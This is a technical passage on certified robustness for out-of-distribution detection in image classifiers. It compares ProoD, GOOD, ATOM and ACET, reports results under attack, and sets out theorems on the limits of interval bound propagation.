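Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier for each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and compared the results on images from the training out-distribution. Among the shifts with a better AUC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no shift beat outlier exposure, they took the one with the best AUC. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet.

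ProoD does not learn Δ during training, because a larger shift always allows higher confidence on in-distribution images. Training would keep increasing Δ until q was close to 1 everywhere, and ProoD would then be an ordinary outlier-exposure classifier without guarantees.

### Accuracy, size and guarantees

For the CIFAR datasets, the discriminator has three convolutional layers, one average-pooling layer and two fully connected layers. It takes up 11 MB, while GOOD's network takes up 135 MB. The classifier is a ResNet18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet50 for Restricted ImageNet, and the discriminator adds less than a third to its memory. Training the CIFAR discriminator took about 16 hours on one GPU, and training the classifier took just over four hours.

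The training outliers came from OpenImages for the CIFAR datasets. For Restricted ImageNet, they were the ImageNet photographs that don't belong to its classes. ProoD's accuracy is practically the same as that of the same classifier without a discriminator:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01% | 94.91% | 94.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38% | 77.25% | 77.16% |
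| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34% | 97.10% | 97.25% |

The small differences in accuracy between outlier exposure and ProoD are probably due to chance. In five runs on CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, outlier exposure averaged 95.56% and ProoD averaged 95.60%, and ProoD's accuracy varied by about 0.1 points from run to run.

The next table shows detection results at a radius of 0.01 for OOD images that look clearly different from the training data.

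| Classifier's task and OOD test images | AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10: classrooms | 100.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10: smooth noise | 99.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10: uniform noise | 99.9 | 35.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100: house numbers | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100: classrooms | 100.0 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet: aircraft | 99.8 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
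| Restricted ImageNet: cars | 99.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet: uniform noise | 99.8 | 79.7 | 95.2 |

ProoD guarantees an AUC of at least 53.3 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, a large worst-case improvement over outlier exposure, whose adversarial AUC is 0.0. The guarantee is still modest, and an attacker can lower ProoD's AUC to 54.1. Section 7 covers the weaker results between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as well as the false positive rates, for which ProoD gives almost no guarantee.

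Except on uniform noise, the guaranteed and adversarial AUC in the table differ by at most 1.4 points. A more precise method than IBP could therefore improve these guarantees very little, and the low values reflect real weaknesses of the model.

Uniform noise is a surprising exception. It looks nothing like a photograph, yet the CIFAR-10 discriminator separates the two hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 53.8. The discriminator was trained with photographs as outliers, and what it learned apparently does not carry over to noise. The classifier handles noise well even under attack, with an adversarial AUC of 98.2 for outlier exposure alone. The certificate does not reflect this because it is computed without the classifier. Meinke and colleagues instead suspect that a stronger attack might succeed, and the available figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

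The shift of 5 makes the guarantees for CIFAR-100 low. With 100 classes, an OOD image with a certified logit of −1 has a confidence bound of 98.2%. A classifier that is wrong on almost a quarter of its test images will often have confidence below 98.2%. The discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUC of 58.2 against house numbers. Even so, ProoD produces a usable CIFAR-100 classifier with some guarantee, which GOOD did not.

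On CIFAR-10, neither method has better guarantees on every out-of-distribution test set. The retrained GOOD80 guarantees an AUC of 43.4 against house numbers and 70.6 against classrooms, while ProoD guarantees 53.3 and 58.3. GOOD80 also performs better under attack, with adversarial AUCs of 76.8 and 93.6. ProoD's main advantages are its accuracy and its better detection of unaltered out-of-distribution images.

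ProoD's guarantees also extend beyond the training radius. At 8/255, about three times that radius, the CIFAR-10 model still had a guaranteed AUC of 46.9 against house numbers and 50.2 against classrooms.

Making the discriminator larger did not improve the guarantees. Meinke and colleagues trained ten discriminators of five to eight layers on CIFAR-10, with parameter counts that differed by a factor of roughly a hundred. The guaranteed AUC against held-out images from 80 Million Tiny Images stayed between about 69 and 74, with no visible relation to size. These runs used a shorter schedule of 300 epochs, which may have disadvantaged the largest networks. But the result fits the analysis in section 3, where extra depth made tight bounds harder to achieve.

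### Confidence far from all data

ProoD's negative output weights also prevent the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks far from the training data. As section 1 explained, a straight line from the origin eventually stays in one of the network's linear regions, where the growing gaps between the logits push the confidence towards 100%. The line cannot keep switching regions because they are convex, so it cannot re-enter one it has left. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only slows this growth.

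Hein and colleagues also measured how far out this happens by multiplying images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the resulting images back to valid pixel values, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. Training with ACET raised the median factor to 45.3 and cut the share of overconfident clipped images to 3.4%, but a large enough factor still produced high confidence.

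ProoD can avoid this because its confidence bound depends only on the discriminator. Follow the points βx along a line from the origin, with β growing, until they stay in one of the discriminator's linear regions. There, the outputs of the last hidden layer are

h(βx) = β·u + d,

where u and d are fixed lists with one number per hidden unit. ReLU outputs are never negative, so no entry of u can be negative, or that unit's output would eventually fall below zero. Now assume that u is not zero in every entry. Then at least one entry is positive. With output weights w and bias b, the discriminator's logit is

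g(βx) = β·(w·u) + w·d + b.

All the weights in w are negative, so w·u is negative and g goes to −∞ as β grows. Hence q approaches 0, and the bound (K−1)/K · q + 1/K approaches 1/K. For large enough β, every class therefore gets nearly the same probability, regardless of the classifier's output.

The theorem needs the assumption that u is not all zeros, meaning that at least one unit in the last hidden layer keeps growing along the line. This can fail. Consider a discriminator with the two hidden units of the small network in section 2:

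g = 3 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5).

Along the direction (1, 0), both units grow and g = 4 − 3β once β exceeds 0.5, consistent with the theorem. Along (−1, 0), both units stay off, so g is 3 and q is 95% at any distance. The same happens in a quarter of all directions. In these directions the confidence need not fall to 1/K, although it cannot approach 100% because g never exceeds the bias.

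A discriminator with 128 units in its last hidden layer is more likely to have one that keeps growing. Meinke and colleagues searched for exceptions from 100 starting points, maximising g for 20,000 steps on a sphere of radius 100 and then for another 20,000 on one of radius 1,000. Along every direction they found, q eventually fell to zero, but a failed attack does not prove that there are no exceptions.

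The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes low. The certificates for individual balls hold with or without it. The negative weights it requires had no noticeable effect on accuracy or detection.

### Attacks on ATOM and ACET

ATOM and ACET aim for robust detection but provide no certificates, so the evidence for their robustness is that attacks on them have failed. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds an extra output class for OOD inputs and uses its probability to detect them. In each epoch, the current network scores 400,000 random outliers, and training uses 100,000 of the harder ones. For the CIFAR datasets, ATOM skips the very hardest outliers because they may show objects from the known classes. Training applies a five-step attack to half the images in each batch.

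Chen and colleagues tested ATOM, and their own version of ACET, with a 40-step attack at a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released models at a smaller radius of 0.01. Any perturbation within 0.01 is also within 8/255, so a model that is robust at 8/255 is at least as robust at 0.01.

| Model | Reported adversarial AUC, 8/255, average of six test sets | New attack, 0.01, house numbers | New attack, 0.01, classrooms |
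|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 8.6 | 40.0 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 88.0 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 95.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

Three of the four models had almost no robustness against house numbers. The fourth, the CIFAR-10 version of ACET, withstood the new attacks, but its accuracy was only 91.5%. In the original experiments, ATOM's average on CIFAR-10 had already fallen from 88.9 to 83.8 when Chen and colleagues increased the attack to 100 steps with five restarts, so the weaker attack had not found the worst case.

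The overestimates probably occur because there is no usable gradient around OOD images, the problem described in section 1. ATOM's extra class adds another way for the gradient to vanish. The attack by Chen and colleagues tries to increase −log p, where p is the probability of the extra class. The derivative of −log p with respect to that class's logit is −(1 − p). If p is very close to 1, a computer can round it to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. The search then stays where it started and returns the original image as the worst case, even if the network assigns high confidence to another image in the ball.

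Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks and kept the worst result for each image. One attack starts from seven points: a version of the image with reduced contrast, three random points in the ball, and three copies with a tiny amount of noise. It halves its step size whenever a step fails to raise the confidence. Another, SquareAttack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images. On most test sets, ProoD's certificates show that no attack on ProoD could do more than 1.4 points better than this combination. They don't show that the combination works equally well on other models, and it did worse against the released GOOD80 model than the earlier attack by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

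Retraining ATOM and ACET at the radius of 0.01 gave erratic results. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's adversarial AUC was 98.8 on one collection of scenes but 22.3 on held-out images from OpenImages, the out-distribution it was trained on. On CIFAR-100, ATOM did much better than ProoD. Its adversarial AUC on house numbers was 67.0, while ProoD's worst-case AUC is at most 19.8. However, ATOM's accuracy was 68.3%, about nine points below ProoD's. ATOM is the more robust detector on CIFAR-100 if the attacks came close to the true worst case, but nobody has proved that they did.

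An independent test also found ATOM weaker than reported on CIFAR-10. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUC of 44.7 over eight OOD test sets when a 100-step attack at 8/255 altered the OOD images. When the attack instead altered the CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar, the AUC fell to 15.6. ProoD has no guarantee against this second attack either, because its certificates only prevent an attacker from making an OOD image pass as familiar.

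Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose a detector that addresses both problems. Like ProoD, it has a separate discriminator, but this one uses the features of a network that is already robust to attacks. Its training includes altered versions of both in-distribution and OOD images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 86.2 with altered OOD images and 83.7 with altered CIFAR-10 images. These figures are much higher than ProoD's guarantees at that radius, but they were measured using only one type of gradient attack with one random start, plus adversarial images made on other networks. ATOM's figures came from a similar test.

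Later work on certified detection still uses ProoD as a point of comparison. In one comparison, *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a ProoD model retrained with its published settings. It also introduces a successor based on smoothing, a different way to certify a network, which section 9 covers. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes both GOOD and ProoD as certified methods and notes that robust detectors based on outlier exposure share the general drawbacks of that approach.

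## What no interval-certified network can do

Larger discriminators did not improve ProoD's guarantees, and GOOD never produced a usable CIFAR-100 classifier. Training may have failed to find networks that would do better, or IBP's bounds may be too crude for any such network to exist. Several theorems help distinguish these explanations by describing which functions a network can compute while keeping its interval bounds tight.

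### Certifiable networks exist for every continuous function

According to the classical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. That theorem concerns only the outputs at single points. Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. Take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

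1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the true output range is 0 to 1. IBP returns −1 to 2 for the first network because it treats the two ReLU terms as independent. In the second network, the inner part ranges from −1 to 1 and the outer ReLU sets negative values to zero, so IBP returns exactly 0 to 1.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

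The construction cuts the function's range into slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs how much of the slice the function fills, and the complete network adds up these outputs. On a given box, IBP correctly bounds the slices well below the function's minimum as full and those well above its maximum as empty. Only the slices next to the minimum and maximum cause errors, and each bound is off by at most two slices, or δ.

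Any trained classifier therefore has a counterpart that is practically as accurate, and IBP can prove nearly everything about this counterpart that an exact verifier could prove about the original. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find the counterpart, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) ext「ends the theorem to almost all common activation functions. The extension requires only that copies of the activation function can be combined into a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1.

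The networks in these proofs are far too large to build. Wang and colleagues note that the size of the networks grows exponentially with the size of the function's domain. The constructions add up local bumps on a grid, and even a grid with two positions for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 points, a number with 925 digits.

Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can turn every network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds. Wang and colleagues studied the problem of estimating the smallest and largest output of a given network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for both guarantees an error of at most 0.5. They proved that, under the same assumption, guaranteeing any smaller error is harder than the NP-complete problems. An efficient conversion method would solve this problem, because one IBP pass through the new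 network would give the range. The result concerns the worst case, so training may still find tight networks for particular tasks, as GOOD did for house numbers.

### Alternating labels and one hidden layer

The first negative results come from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which uses a dataset of points on a line. A "flip" is the point 2i with the label (−1)^i, so the points 2, 4, 6 and 8 have the labels −1, 1, −1 and 1. A network classifies k flips if its output equals the label at each of the first k points. It is provably robust at radius α if IBP also proves that the output keeps the label's sign everywhere within α of each point.

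For any α above 0 and up to 1, interval analysis provably cannot certify a ReLU network with one hidden layer as robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more flips, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At α = 0.5, nine flips are enough to rule out certification.

A network of this kind computes

f(x) = M_1·ReLU(N_1·x + b_1) + … + M_n·ReLU(N_n·x + b_n) + d.

Its graph consists of straight pieces. Each unit bends the graph at one place, changing the slope by |M_i·N_i|. The unit is off on one side of the bend and stays on everywhere on the other side.

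For nine flips, the output must alternate between −1 and 1 at the points 2, 4, …, 18. The average slope between neighbouring points is 1 or −1, so the slope must change by at least 2 around every turn. Five of these turns are at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. A unit that bends the graph upwards at a valley cannot also bend it downwards at a peak, and no unit can contribute to the bends at two valleys or two peaks. The sizes of the slope changes between 4 and 16 therefore add up to at least 10. Each unit that causes these changes stays active either to the right or to the left of its bend, so the units active on one of these sides account for at least 5 of that total.

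Suppose these units point to the right. They are then all on throughout the interval from 17.5 to 18.5 around the last flip. Their slopes largely cancel in the real network, but IBP adds their absolute values. Its output interval therefore extends at least 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 to each side of its centre. Since the output at 18 is −1, an interval this wide includes zero, and IBP cannot confirm the label. Further bends close to 18 could move the centre away from zero, but they would widen the interval by at least as much. If the units point to the left, the same happens at the first flip. Mirman and colleagues prove the general theorem by induction on this accumulation.

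The network may be perfectly robust even though IBP cannot prove it. For any set of labelled points on a line, the paper also gives a one-hidden-layer network that keeps the right sign around every point, as a zigzag does for the flips.

### Three points and any number of layers

Adding layers removes this obstacle, but no ReLU network can meet a stricter requirement. For points x_1 to x_n with labels −1 or 1, let r be half the smallest l-infinity distance between any two of them. A network is completely provably robust if, for every point and every ε < r, the IBP output interval for the ball of radius ε around that point contains only values with the same sign as the point's label.

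Mirman and colleagues proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or connections, is completely provably robust on the three points −2, 0 and 2 with the labels −1, 1 and −1.

Suppose a network met the demand with r = 1. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. The proof then uses a more general theorem: if a ReLU network gives several inputs the same output y, IBP also returns an interval containing y for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs. So the IBP output includes zero for some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1. IBP output intervals never shrink when the input interval grows, so the output for [−ε, ε] also includes zero if ε is the larger of |a| and |b|. Since this ε is below 1, this contradicts the assumption.

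The general theorem holds because some operation in the network has to merge different inputs. Addition, for example, turns both (0, 1) and (1, 0) into 1. The entries' midpoints, 0.5 and 0.5, also sum to 1. A smaller input interval is enough for IBP to include both midpoints, and IBP then combines them even if no single input produces both. A ReLU can merge two different negative numbers into 0, but it also turns every number between them into 0.

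Mirman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that classifies the three points robustly:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

u = ReLU(2 − h1 − h2), v = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2)

f = u − ReLU(1 − v)

The sum h1 + h2 equals |x|. The output is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = ±1 and to −1 at x = ±2, and returns to 0 at x = ±3.

| Inputs | True range of f | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
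| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 to 3 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 |

In the middle row, IBP lets h1 and h2 both reach 1, although one of them is always zero. In the last row, it combines u = 1, which occurs at x = 1, with v = 1, which occurs at x = 3. The IBP interval is [1 − 2ε, 1] for a ball of radius ε around 0, and [−1, 2ε − 1] for a ball of the same radius around −2 or 2. IBP can therefore prove the labels only for radii below 0.5, although the network is robust at every radius below 1.

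The theorem depends on the activation function. If a network could apply the absolute value as a single operation, it could compute 1 − |x|, and IBP would bound this exactly. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not carry over to such activation functions. In preliminary experiments, however, replacing ReLU with these functions did not make training or proofs easier.

### The gap between the regions

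The positive theorem and the three-point theorem are compatible because the first allows an error of δ, while the second requires proofs right up to a boundary where the output is zero and any positive error is too much. A gap between the certified regions removes this obstacle because the output can change sign within it.

A small network shows this for the same three points. Define a step that rises from 0 to 1 between c − 0.1 and c + 0.1:

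s_c(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − c + 0.1)).

The network f = 2·s_(−1) − 2·s_1 − 1 steps up at −1 and down at 1. On the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, IBP computes that the first step is exactly 1 and the second exactly 0, so f is exactly 1. On the intervals of the same radius around −2 and 2, IBP computes that f is exactly −1, so it proves all three labels with no looseness.

IBP's bound is loose only inside the gap. On the interval from −0.95 to 0.95, the first step can be as low as 0.75 and the second as high as 0.25. These extremes occur at opposite ends of the interval, but IBP combines them and returns a lower bound of 0, although the true minimum is 0.5. Steeper steps move the failure closer to 1, but it would reach 1 only if the slope were infinite.

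The same design handles the nine flips at radius 0.9, using eight steps. Its second ReLU layer cuts off the accumulated interval width before the steps are added together, which a single hidden layer cannot do.

This limits what the three-point theorem can explain. Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining why certified networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, the journal version (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), describes a paradox in which every dataset has a robust classifier but some simple datasets have no provably robust one. The paradox holds when the proofs must extend to the halfway point between classes. Practical certificates cover changes of only a few brightness levels, which presumably leave wide gaps between images of different classes. The theorem does not rule out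 an accurate certified network at such radii, and the difficulty of finding one is a more likely obstacle.

The theorems also assume exact real numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that the limit does not hold for the rounded numbers that computers use. They proved that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network has IBP bounds equal to the rounded function's exact minimum and maximum on every box. The continuity argument fails here because the output can jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring floating-point numbers.

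This works even without an activation function, when the network would be affine in exact arithmetic and all its nonlinearity comes from rounding. A machine that added the terms in a different order could compute a different function, so the result is more useful as a correction to the theory than as a way to build detectors.

### Tighter bounds have limits too

IBP is the simplest of a family of methods called convex relaxations, which enclose a network's possible values in a convex shape. IBP uses a box, while CROWN and its equivalent, DeepPoly, use linear bounds. The triangle relaxation is the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately. If a ReLU's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it encloses the pair (x, ReLU(x)) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several units together and so preserve some of the dependence between them.

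In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked when such bounds can be exact, meaning that the network computes the given function and the relaxation returns the function's true minimum and maximum on every box, with no δ allowed. The table shows which piecewise linear functions of a single input always have such a network.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
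|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP handles the first column because a rising function is a sum of steps like those above. It fails on convex functions as simple as |x|, which gives x and −x the same output.

With two inputs, every relaxation that treats units separately fails to give exact bounds for some functions. No ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on all boxes, even though the function's exact range is easy to find. Because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the range. For the network y + ReLU(x − y) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5.

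Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that a multi-neuron relaxation does reach 1 in this example. However, they also proved that multi-neuron relaxations cannot be exact for all networks, even if they treat all the units of a layer together. In their example, the first layers turn a square of inputs into a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute

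|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

whose true minimum on this set is 1. Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as one likes. Enclosing several layers together does not help in general either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once. The proofs are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

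Two remedies restore exactness. One is to split the inputs into smaller regions until each layer maps every region to a convex set, much like the case-splitting verifiers in section 3. The other is to rewrite the network, which Mao and colleagues do for any given input region by appending layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. But this requires already knowing the minimum and maximum, and for a single fixed box the same clipping, written as two nested ReLUs, would make IBP exact too. The real advantage of multi-neuron relaxations is that they are exact for functions like max(x, y) without either remedy.

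Relaxations tighter than IBP have so far been disappointing for training. Baader, Müller and colleagues point out that the best training methods still relied on IBP, because tighter relaxations make the optimisation much harder. They suggest that solving this problem could allow tighter relaxations to produce better networks.

### What this implies for low confidence

The theorems are about classification and output ranges, so their consequences for OOD inputs are a matter of inference. The positive theorem carries over easily. Suppose that no in-distribution image lies inside any of the balls around a given set of OOD images. A continuous function can then set all logits to zero throughout those balls and still give every in-distribution image a high confidence in the right class. By the universal approximation theorem, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of zero for every logit on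 those balls. No logit difference can then exceed 2δ. With ten classes and δ = 0.1, the certified confidence is at most

1 / (1 + 9·e^(−0.2)) = 11.9%.

IBP therefore does not rule out a detector with much better guarantees than GOOD or ProoD. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such a network to be small or training to find it, and it does not provide a function that recognises unseen OOD images.

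The three-point theorem only partly applies to OOD detection, because OOD detection needs no certificates around in-distribution images. On a line with cats at −2, dogs at 2 and OOD inputs around 0, a discriminator like ProoD's should have a high logit on both sides and a low one in the middle. If its logit crosses the rejection threshold at −1 and 1, it has the same value at both points, so by the general theorem IBP cannot certify a logit below the threshold on every ball between them.

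A single classifier like GOOD can avoid this limit. Let the logit for cat be −x and the logit for dog be x. The confidence is lowest at 0, and IBP's bound on the ball of radius ε is exact:

1 / (1 + e^(−2ε)).

It stays below 88.1%, the confidence at −1 and 1, for every ε below 1. The logit difference has opposite signs at the two boundaries, so the network does not have to merge them. If there were dogs on both sides, the difference would be the same at both boundaries and the limit would apply again.

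The limit also disappears if the in-distribution inputs are in the middle and the OOD inputs on both sides. The discriminator

g = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. IBP bounds it exactly on any interval that lies entirely to one side of zero, so it can certify the OOD inputs right up to the boundary. This network has a positive bias and negative output weights, as ProoD's discriminator does. Around 0 its intervals are as loose as in the example by Mirman and colleagues, but no certificate is needed there.

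The one-hidden-layer theorem is harder to avoid. With nine flips, both end points have the label −1. If −1 stands for OOD, the five OOD points alternate with four in-distribution points, and the argument above still shows that IBP fails at one of the end points. ProoD's discriminator has several hidden layers, so this theorem does not apply to it.

None of these limits explains why ProoD's guarantees are low on most test sets, since the attacks in section 5 showed that loose bounds are only a small reason for this.

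## Guarantees for inputs that resemble the training data

An OOD image that closely resembles the training data is hard to reject even when it is unaltered. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual test is CIFAR-100, whose classes include wolves, buses and pickup trucks. One of the attack-resistant scores that Stoica and colleagues tested in 2026 had a false positive rate of 61.7% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. A certificate must cover every image in the ball, not just the unaltered one.

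### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The table shows results at ε = 0.01. The first two rows come from Bitterwolf and colleagues and the others from Meinke and colleagues.

| Model | Training outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80 | Tiny Images | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD100 | Tiny Images | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| ProoD | Tiny Images | 96.0 | 43.9 | 41.9 |
| GOOD80, retrained | OpenImages | 76.7 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
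| GOOD100, retrained | OpenImages | 67.8 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
| ProoD | OpenImages | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |

The main guarantees in the two papers are 42.3 for GOOD80 and 46.1 for ProoD, but these models were trained with different outliers. With the same outliers, their guarantees are within about a point of each other. ProoD does better on unaltered images, where its AUC is 10 to 13 points higher.

The choice of training outliers matters a good deal here. CIFAR-100 was selected from Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection resemble the test images even after the CIFAR images are removed. With outliers from OpenImages instead, ProoD detects unaltered CIFAR-100 images no better than an ordinary classifier, which has an AUC of 90.0.

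A guaranteed AUC of 42.3 means that 42.3% of the pairs stay in the right order whatever an attacker does within the radius. The certificates prove nothing about the other 57.7%. A detector that scored images at random would get 50, so this result does not show that GOOD80 beats chance under attack. It probably doesn't, because the attack lowered its AUC to 48.2 on a sample of 1,000 images. The guarantee is still useful, since the same attack lowered the AUC of outlier exposure to 11.0. GOOD100's guarantee is slightly above 50, but its AUC of 70.0 on unaltered images is well below the 84.3 of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

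Average confidences show the same problem. GOOD80's average confidence is 64.1% on CIFAR-10, which it was trained to recognise, and 23.1% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. But its average certified bound on CIFAR-100 is 64.4%, slightly above its average confidence on CIFAR-10. The chimpanzee in section 1 is an unusually good case because its bound for the whole ball, 22.7%, is lower than GOOD80's average confidence on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

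Certifying more of the training outliers lowers the bounds, but also lowers the confidence on CIFAR-10 almost as much. From GOOD60 to GOOD95, the average bound on CIFAR-100 falls from 75.4% to 52.0%, while the average confidence on CIFAR-10 falls from 71.7% to 53.1%. The house-number classifier does not have this problem. With GOOD100, its average confidence on house numbers is 91.5% and its average bound on CIFAR-100 is 16.7%.

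The reverse task, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, is even harder. ProoD's AUC on it is 76.6 and its guaranteed AUC is 17.3.

Resemblance does not fully determine the guarantee, though. GOOD80 separates unaltered house numbers from CIFAR-10 much better than it does CIFAR-100 images, but its guarantee is lower for house numbers (38.0) than for CIFAR-100 (42.3). With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, ProoD's guarantees are lowest for noise.

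### Handwritten letters and a digit classifier

The effect of resemblance is clearest for digits. Besides photographs and pictures of clothing, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the MNIST version of GOOD100 on three collections of written characters at ε = 0.3:

| OOD test images | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters A to J in computer fonts (notMNIST) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
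| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten characters from 20 alphabets (Omniglot) | 98.6 | 50.7 | 1.8 |

The first two collections both contain letters, but only the handwritten letters resemble the digits in style. The guarantee seems to depend on how the images look rather than what they mean.

GOOD100 does very well on unaltered letters, although its training included no letter dataset. Its average confidence is 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, while the outlier-exposure classifier averages 87.9% on letters. GOOD100 is most confident about i and l, which often look like a 1. It is also surprisingly confident about y, but usually unsure about o, which people often can't tell from a zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that GOOD100 uses different features than people do.

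However, the certificates guarantee very little. The average upper bound on confidence is 99.2% for handwritten letters, which is higher than the average confidence on digits, and no version of GOOD has a guaranteed AUC above 5.6. GOOD100's measured robustness is also unimpressive, with an adversarial AUC of 53.8, close to that of outlier exposure (50.9) and below that of ACET (61.5).

### Guarantees at a fixed threshold

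The next table gives false positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues measured these rates at ε = 0.01, and the CIFAR-10 models in this table were trained with OpenImages. A detector that rejected 5% of all images at random would have a false positive rate of 95%.

| Detector and task | OOD test images | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
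|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| GOOD80, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 84.8% | 100.0% |
| Discriminator alone, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Discriminator alone, Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 59.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% |

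ProoD rejects every unaltered classroom image, but it cannot guarantee that it will reject any of them under attack. The attack got 98.7% of these images past the threshold, so a loose bound is not the only reason the guarantees are missing. The attack also raised the share of smooth noise images that pass the threshold from 0% to 100%.

The discriminator provides a better guarantee by itself than as part of ProoD, because ProoD's threshold also depends on the classifier. Suppose the discriminator gives an image of a dog q = 95%, but the classifier assigns only 50% to the dog class. With ten classes, the final confidence is 0.95 · 0.5 + 0.05/10 = 48%. Now take an OOD image for which the largest possible q is 50%. The discriminator is guaranteed to rank the dog higher. But ProoD's certificate has to cover the case where the classifier's confidence is 100%, so the bound for the OOD image is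 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%, above the dog's 48%. Uncertain classifications like this one lower the threshold so far that almost no OOD image has a bound below it.

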